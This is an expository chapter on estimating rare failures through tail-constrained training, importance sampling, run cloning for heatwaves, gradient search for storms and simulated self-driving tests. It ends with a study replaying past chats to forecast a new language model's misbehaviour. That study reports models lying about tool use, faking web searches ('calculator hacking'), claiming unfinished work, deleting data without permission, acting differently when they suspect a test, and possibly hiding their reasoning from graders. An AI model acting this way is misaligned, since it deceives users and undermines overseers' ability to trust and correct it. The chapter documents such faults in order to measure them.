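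### Adding an assumed tail to the training

If the data contain no extremes, the builder can supply what is known about them from elsewhere. Chang and Sapsis do this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

average error on the training examples + *λ* × distance between the model's outputs and an assumed distribution.

The first term keeps the model accurate where there are data. The second uses the Wasserstein distance to penalize the model if its outputs as a whole do not have the assumed tail. For this term, each output is a single number that measures how extreme a case is, such as the highest rainfall anywhere on a map. The parameter *λ* balances the two terms, and in a simple example, varying it from 0.0001 to 10 hardly changed the results.

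The assumed distribution might come from physical theory, from a longer record that lacks the detail needed for training, or from an extreme-value curve like those in the last section. Chang and Sapsis used the true distribution in most of their experiments, so the results show how well the method can work when the tail is known correctly, and a builder who assumed the wrong curve would do worse.

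In the simple example, they hid a narrow peak in a two-dimensional landscape and trained networks on 100 points that all lay outside it. An ordinary network fitted the rest of the landscape but missed the peak. Networks trained with the extra term produced high values about as often as they should, but in the wrong places. Over 20 training runs, the location of the highest point had a standard deviation of 4.0, although the true peak was only 2.9 from the centre.

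Chang and Sapsis found the same weakness with real data when they trained networks to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones, leaving the extreme events out of the training data. An ordinary network mostly missed the extremes. The network with the extra term produced rain of the right intensity, but not always in the right place, and in one example it added an extreme to a map that should have had none. They describe the outputs as candidate extremes, because matching the tail of the distribution does not recover where, when or how an extreme arises.

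Test inputs do not have to match a particular day, so wrong locations matter less than in a forecast. They still matter if some places are more vulnerable than others, or if the mechanism affects how the system responds. The frequencies are only as accurate as the assumed tail, so a builder who is unsure of the tail's shape should again try several.

Another option is to add examples of extremes to the training data. Giving more weight to rare events doesn't help if the data contain none, and Sun and colleagues note that training generators repeatedly on their own output can make them worse. They consider physics-based simulators a more promising source, since the laws of motion still hold in storms stronger than any on record. But a simulator left to run produces such storms about as rarely as nature does.

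## Steering a simulator towards rare events

A *simulator* generates inputs by running a model of the process that produces them in the world, such as the equations of motion for air or a set of rules for how drivers react to each other. Estimating the rate of a rare event by counting how often it occurs takes many runs. If an event has probability *p* per run, *N* runs contain about *pN* events, with a standard deviation of about √(*pN*), so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(*pN*). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 events, or 100 million runs for an event that occurs once in a million runs.

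Builders therefore push the simulator towards the event and then correct for the push.

### Importance sampling

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the simulator, left alone, produces the input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system under test fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all inputs. Now choose another distribution, *q*, under which dangerous inputs are more common, and multiply and divide by it:

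failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from *q*, in which each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. *Importance sampling* estimates this average by drawing *N* inputs from *q*, adding up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of those on which the system fails, and dividing by *N*. The estimate is correct on average for any *q* that can produce every failure that *p* can produce.

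Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and *q* raises it to 1 in 100 by making every way the event can happen more likely by the same factor. Each event then has a weight of 0.000001/0.01, or 1/10,000. Ten thousand runs contain about 100 events, so the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, which is one in a million. The number of events has a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling needs ten thousand times as many runs for the same precision.

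### When a few weights dominate

Every event in that example has the same weight, which is the best possible case. Suppose half of all crashes happen when a car cuts in and half when a car runs a red light, so each kind has a true rate of 0.5 in a million runs. The builder, thinking mainly of cut-ins, chooses a *q* that produces cut-in crashes in 1 run in 100 but red-light crashes in only 1 in 10 million. The weights are then 1/20,000 for a cut-in crash and 5 for a red-light crash.

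A batch of 10,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no red-light crash. The estimate is then about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 10%. In the other 0.1% of batches, a single red-light crash adds 5/10,000 to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high. The average estimate over all possible batches equals the true rate, but a builder with only one batch will almost always get about half that rate.

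Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, warn that the usual check, the spread of the weights, doesn't catch this problem. The spread looks acceptable because the sampler has not yet reached the region where the weights are huge. With a bad enough *q*, importance sampling can be worse than plain sampling, and its variance can be infinite, as Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond exponential tilting*.

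One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the inputs from *p* itself. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a share into its *q*. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate is at least as precise as plain sampling with a tenth of the runs. This prevents the worst errors, but it would not have helped in the example, where the troublesome weight was only 5 but did damage because it was far larger than the others.

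Long runs make the problem worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose each step multiplies the weight by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4% per step and reaches about 50 after 100 steps. The usual rule of thumb divides the number of runs by this figure, so 10,000 runs of 100 steps are worth about 200 equally weighted ones, and 10,000 runs of 200 steps are worth about four. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes the same rapid decay with longer runs and with more variables in the simulated system.

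### A driving test with tuned human errors

Traffic simulations have many steps and many vehicles, so their builders must steer sparingly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which self-driving software drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. A model based on real driving data gives the probability of each action the other drivers might take in a given situation.

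Ordinary driving data contain too few crashes to show how often people cause them. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance, at every time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. To set these chances, they repeatedly ran the simulation, compared the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics, and multiplied the probability of each kind of mistake by a factor between 0.5 and 2. After tuning, the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked, since they had tuned the mistakes to crash statistics.

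For each vehicle near the tested car, the program multiplies the natural probability of each possible action by the estimated chance that the action leads to a crash, then adds up the products. It makes dangerous actions more likely only for the vehicle with the highest total. All other vehicles behave naturally, so their ratios are 1. All ratios are also 1 when no vehicle poses a danger. This leaves far fewer factors in the weight.

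The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the test to Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving program. From about 3,500 laps, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The steered traffic also exposed a fault in which Autoware replanned its path and got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment. Autoware's developers have since fixed the fault.

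However, the Autoware result doesn't show how well importance sampling would work on software about as safe as a human driver, where the method matters most. Plain simulation of such software would need some 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes, whereas Autoware crashes every 330 miles and hardly needs importance sampling. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of all objects, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect an object. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, already describes the same number of laps, so the estimate is a poor guide to current software.

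Liu and colleagues also stress-tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, and it passed six. When a pedestrian crossed the road outside a crosswalk, Autoware hit them in 79% of cases. The researchers chose these cases to cover different levels of difficulty and did not weight them by how often they occur on the road, so the 79% figure is not an estimate of how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians in real use.

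Other simulated tests aim to produce realistic crashes without estimating how often crashes would happen. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, start from ordinary traffic scenes and use records of real crashes to steer a diffusion model of traffic towards similar crashes. In crashes from two earlier generators, the other driver mostly accelerated into the collision. Real drivers tend to brake first, and so do the drivers in the new crashes. The set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes broadly follows the real mix of crash types, and it showed clearer differences between five driving programs than ordinary traffic did. It can be used to rank the programs, but not to estimate how often any of them would crash.

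### Cloning the promising runs

Importance sampling needs the probability of every step under both the original and the steered simulator. A typical weather simulator has no such probabilities, since each state determines the next. *Splitting* methods leave the simulator's rules unchanged and select which runs to continue. They start many runs, pause them at intervals, clone those that seem to be heading for the event and stop some of the others. Each clone gets a tiny random disturbance, which chaos soon amplifies into different weather.

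Suppose the algorithm assigns four runs 2, 1, ½ and ½ expected copies. It makes two copies of the first, continues the second, and keeps one of the last two at random. Each copy's weight is one divided by its run's expected number of copies. The two copies of the first run have weight ½ each, the second run has weight 1, and the run kept at random has weight 2. On average, every original run keeps a total weight of 1, so the weighted frequency of the event is still correct.

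The hard part is deciding which runs are promising. Earlier studies often used the current value of the quantity of interest, which works for hot summers but works badly for one-week heatwaves, because today's temperature poorly predicts the temperature in ten days. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used an AI weather forecaster instead. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model that needs little enough computing that they could check the results by brute force.

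They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July, targeting the week from 1 August. At each of the last three pauses, five days apart, the forecaster made 100 forecasts from the current state of every run. The average predicted temperature for the target week determined how many copies each run would get. They repeated the experiment ten times for France and ten times for the US Midwest, and compared the results with 50,000 ordinary runs.

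The cloned runs gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 runs was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. Cloning runs by their current temperature gave estimates that levelled off beyond about once in 100 years, falsely suggesting that heatwaves could get no hotter. A generalized Pareto tail fitted to 400 ordinary runs was consistent with the truth, but its uncertainty range was up to four times as wide for heatwaves of about once in 10,000 years. The cloned runs also supply complete weather that a builder could feed to a system under test, while a fitted tail supplies only a temperature.

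For heatwaves that occur about once in 10,000 years, cloning produced more than 100 times as many examples as the same number of ordinary runs. For the US Midwest, it also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate their probability equally precisely by a factor of more than 100. For France, that factor peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall is mostly due to sampling error, because they measured precision from only ten repetitions. They attribute the gap between the regions to less skilful forecasts for France, possibly because the forecaster was given no soil moisture data.

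These factors leave out the computing time for the forecasts. The forecaster was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim, and it had to make 300 forecasts per run. If that ratio holds for large batches, the forecasts took roughly ten times as long as the simulation they guided, and a hundredfold reduction in computing time shrinks to about ninefold. With a slower, more detailed climate model, the forecasting time would matter much less.

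All runs for a region began from one state of the atmosphere. For France, this was the state that had led to the hottest target week in the forecaster's training data, so "once in 10,000 years" means once in 10,000 repetitions of that particular summer. Estimating the frequency over all summers would require starting earlier in the year or from many different states.

### Searching for a storm by gradient descent

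A builder who wants only one extreme event can search for it directly. Some newer weather models are *differentiable*, which means a program can compute how a small change in any part of the starting weather would alter the forecast. *Gradient descent* uses this to adjust the starting weather step by step, bringing the forecast closer to a chosen outcome.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, applied this to Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in September 2022. They wanted a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which in 2012 turned west and struck the US East Coast. Their program started from the ERA5 weather two days before the target time and repeated four steps 1,000 times:

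1. Run the forecast with NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network.
2. Score the result by how far the pressure near Sandy's landfall point is from a very low target, with penalties for large changes to the starting weather and for noise in the first hour.
3. Compute how the score depends on every part of the starting weather.
4. Adjust the starting weather slightly to improve the score.

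In the altered forecast, Fiona turned west and reached the coast with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. The changes that mattered most were outside the hurricane, in a trough of low pressure that merged with it. Four other hurricanes turned into Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hectopascals. Hakim and Agrawal report that Whittaker and Di Luca used a similar search on the 2021 heatwave that broke the record at Lytton, and found a version 3.7°C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary simulations.

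Some evidence suggests the altered Fiona is physically plausible. Finer versions of NeuralGCM produced nearly the same storm from the same starting weather, with pressures of 927 and 929 hectopascals. The trough was about as cold as the coldest air that weather balloons have measured over Virginia at that time of year since the 1960s. But even the finer versions are too coarse to represent a hurricane's core properly, and Hakim and Agrawal don't know how much this affects the result.

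The search doesn't give the probability of such a storm, which is the combined probability of all the starting states that lead to one. Gradient descent finds a single state and doesn't show how many others would work or how often the atmosphere is in any of them. The storm's strength also depends on how heavily Hakim and Agrawal chose to penalize large changes. The pressure was 940 hectopascals with a penalty five times as heavy and 896 with no penalty.

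They also made 1,000 random changes of about the same average size to Fiona's starting weather, and none produced anything close to the altered storm. By the rule of three, the chance of getting such a storm from such random changes is below about 0.3%. This is still not the storm's probability in nature, because real weather does not vary in that way and a hurricane like Fiona would have to form first.

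If the simulator's random inputs have a known distribution, a builder can use a search for the event to estimate its probability. Li and colleagues search for the most likely input that produces the event, centre *q* near it, and weight the results. In one example with 4,000 random inputs, they estimated probabilities as small as 5 × 10^(−203). However, if the search finds a less likely input instead of the most likely one overall, the rare, huge weights return.

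### Errors in the simulator itself

Every weight contains *p*, and outside the observed data *p* comes from the simulator. The weights therefore correct for the steering but not for errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulator produces an event once in a million runs, but the event really happens once in 100,000. Ten thousand steered runs would give an estimate of one in a million with a standard error of 10%. A million steered runs would reduce the standard error to 1%, but the estimate would still be ten times too low.

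*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (Aditri, 2026) demonstrates this with share prices. The estimates were based on normally distributed daily returns, while the true returns had the same variance but a heavier tail. Importance sampling gave 2.83% as the loss exceeded on 1 day in 200. In the most heavy-tailed case, losses above 2.81% occurred on 1 day in 100, so the method understated the frequency of such losses by about half. More runs made the estimate less variable but did not bring it closer to the true value.

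Errors in the steering are much less harmful. When Lancelin and colleagues ran their AI forecaster by itself 50,000 times, it got the frequency of heatwaves wrong even on a timescale of decades. It was still good enough for choosing which runs to clone, because PlaSim supplied the weather and the probabilities. Similarly, in the driving test, Liu and colleagues choose which vehicle to steer by using a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the software under test. A poor stand-in wastes runs and can bring back the problem of huge weights, but it does not change the rate the estimate eventually converges to. Yang and colleagues correct such stand-ins during the test, which makes the search for failures more efficient but does not change *p*.

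Checking *p* is harder. Lancelin and colleagues ran PlaSim with a fixed level of carbon dioxide and do not address how closely its rare heatwaves match real ones. Liu and colleagues could tune their traffic to real crash statistics, but those come from people driving around other human drivers, so they are of little use for checking how people behave around a car that stops abruptly in a roundabout, as Autoware did.

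A more basic problem is that simulators learned from recorded driving may fail to produce crashes, because recorded drives almost always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that models trained on such drives often predict a harmless outcome even when a collision is imminent. Adding videos of real accidents to the training data made the predicted collisions more realistic while keeping false alarms low. Without such a correction, steering may bring two cars to the point of impact and the simulator may still predict no collision. Reweighting the runs cannot fix this if none of them contains a crash.

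Importance sampling lets a builder who doubts *p* measure how much the results depend on it, by reweighting the same runs for a different *p*. For example, if drivers overlook their neighbours twice as often as the simulator assumes, the weight of a crash that began with a single oversight roughly doubles. Reweighting takes almost no computation, but it works only for assumptions that the builder thinks to vary and for kinds of crash that the runs already contain.

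## Replaying past conversations to test a new language model

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* takes people's past conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. This avoids the need to simulate what people will type into a chatbot, which nobody can do reliably. Williams and colleagues tested the method on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

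The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, keep the prefix (everything up to and including that message) and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, have another language model grade every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model.
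5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model for a week's menu, then told it to leave out nuts, then asked for a shopping list. If the second message is drawn, the prefix consists of the menu request, the old model's menu and the instruction to leave out nuts. The new model writes a revised menu, and the graders look only at that menu.

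Replaying past conversations is a form of resampling in which the inputs are real and only the reply is new. Because the test inputs are whole prefixes from the record, they keep its mix of topics and languages, and the way each message depends on the ones before it. As with other resampled data, they can't contain a request that isn't in the record.

The old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, and the user responded to them. The replay doesn't show whether the new model would have led the conversation somewhere else, or how the user would have answered its new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

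They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts provide little information about those uses.

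The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of a reply, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a developer will want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing simulated rates for the new model and its predecessor. The simulation gave the right direction for 12 of the 13 large changes in forbidden content, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. The one error was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulation predicted a fall of a third but the rate in use rose by two-thirds.

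The advantage is probably real, but less clear than it looks from those numbers. Three of the 13 cases concern extremist content, which is so rare that the forecasts depended on a few replies. If each simulation covered about 200,000 replies, as seems likely from the sample sizes, the predicted rise for GPT-5.4 was from one flagged reply to two. The challenging prompts tied on the same three cases. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10.

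For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss. The simulation also tended to underestimate large changes. In 10 of its 12 successes, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. Hateful content, for example, became 3.3 times as common with GPT-5.1, but only 1.7 times as common in the simulation.

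### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation also gives a rate that can be compared directly with the rate in use. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
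| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. Most forecasts were much closer, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

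Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, regardless of the model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

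Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, and the results did not support it (*p* = 0.66). Their score was based on how probable each forecast made the observed number of flagged replies. If the true rate is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the penalty relative to a perfect forecast is approximately

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) − (*q* − *p*).

When rates are measured per 100,000 replies, the 21-fold error on calculator hacking adds 73 points to the penalty. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts adds 105 because fabricated facts are much more common. Compared with repeating the old rates, the simulation had a lower penalty on 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average. Three behaviours account for most of the result: the simulation's penalty was about 100 points higher on fabricated facts, 57 higher on calculator hacking, and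 97 lower on lying about tools. Part of the loss may be due to grading, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

Williams and colleagues defend the simulation by noting that it had a smaller error than repeating the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is biased towards the simulation, because repeating the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for those 11 behaviours and by less for the others. Also, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. A better argument for the simulation is that it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, whereas repeating old rates can never predict a change.

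A second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on the challenging prompts. To convert scores on those prompts into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). They do not count this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

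The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not strictly made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts with the same hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome. But a developer deciding in early March would have had only the first set, which beat the challenging prompts in 7 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.13) and didn't beat the old rates on average either.

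### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Graders detect only the misbehaviours they are designed to detect, so the method also includes an open-ended audit. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT during the period. They later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was, according to OpenAI's summary, the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

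An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new behaviours. To calculate how common an undetected behaviour could be, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times, and so possibly being missed, is 0.5%. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

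The resulting threshold is nearly seven times as high as the 3/*N* rule would give, because the audit needs ten occurrences and that rule needs only one. The threshold also holds only if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times, and the evidence for that is weak because it comes from one common behaviour.

### Wrong environment or wrong prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because people have started to ask for different things, or because the replay does not treat the model as the real product does. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The model and the mix of conversations are then the same as in use, so any difference beyond sampling error must come from the *environment*, meaning the software, instructions and tools around the model. Comparing this replay with the original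 one, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes, shows the effect of the prefixes. The two errors multiply:

forecast / rate in use = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / rate in use).

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prefixes can therefore explain a factor of about 2.5 at most in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this.

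This result is reassuring about whether a record of past use goes out of date, but only when use changes slightly. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations date from March 2026. Both sets come from the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

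The age of the prefixes may matter even over a few months. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

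### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. This *evaluation awareness* is a serious problem for invented test scenarios, and replayed conversations should reduce it because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
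|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the whole conversation, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognize from features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

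One of the study's strongest results is that models suspected a test about as often in the replay as in real use. The slightly lower rate in the replay may reflect a flaw in the environment. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues wrote that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and suggested that this happens less often in a replay without simulated tools.

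The experiment also left out one possible clue, because GPT-5.2 replied to prefixes from its own conversations, where the earlier replies were in its own style. Before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect the difference.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A reply in an ordinary chat usually depends on little besides the conversation, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, reading and editing files, running programs and contacting other services. Many of those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also be risky, because it might delete or leak data, the kind of behavior the test is meant to predict.

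Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent, and GPT-5.4 produced the tool results with four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated command gets the same answer as before, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which many commands can actually run;
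- a database of past tool calls and their results from other conversations;
- access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything.

To check realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real run and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated run half the time. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. They also replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's summary, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

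The 49.5% figure comes from one judge. The team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, though they also improved the judge during that time. A better judge might detect more of the simulated runs.

The original run also helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, since the simulator may have to guess the results of actions that are not in the record. This is a particular weakness in a safety test, because a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to involve such actions.

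### A public record that is two or three years old

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its users' private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT, a rare measurement of how much accuracy is lost by using older conversations.

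The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for such old data. The two sources also differ in more than age, since WildChat users agreed to publish their chats and may ask for different things.

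Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5, so some of their figures differ from those in the paper. Their predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, and the correlation was 0.65. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as real use did, even though they are older than the behaviour. An old prefix can evidently reveal a new fault if it lies in how the model handles ordinary requests.

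Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognize dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The paper reports a rise from 2.5 to 3.1 for its three models. The error rose more for some behaviours than for others, and it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

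WildChat did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll connect with *agentic* use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, because six of the eight misaligned behaviours in that average are agentic. The 37 presumably comes from a different kind of average that a few behaviours with almost no flagged replies can dominate. The weakness itself is not in doubt, because a second measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly larger errors.

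About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The sample includes very little of the long, tool-based work that people now give to AI models.

WildChat may still be useful for comparing models from different companies, which do not share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Perhaps ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a more mundane explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts, which any set of prompts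 would reveal. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models when judging replies.

### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, and so would a form of importance sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions.

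Neither approach helps much with abilities that only the new model has, so Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to run other tests aimed at rare and severe failures.

They also note that many of their graders depend on the model's written reasoning. A model that reasoned less openly, or learned to hide its intentions, could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

### Forecasts in later system cards

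OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both models and compared the two simulated rates. If a flaw in the environment doubles both rates, their ratio stays the same. The comparison predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health, with no other significant change in forbidden content. The environment had also improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

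Checking the forecasts after release has been harder to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as well, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. Each improvement to the method makes earlier forecasts harder to check unless the developer keeps a working copy of the old version.

OpenAI partly checked the replay's predictions for the coding agent by monitoring its employees' real use. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI found increases of similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on an older model's record.

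OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same method to 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious misaligned actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a reduction of 53%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A separate replay of 50,319 tasks gave 42 serious flags for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use by its own employees, whose tasks differ from those of the public.

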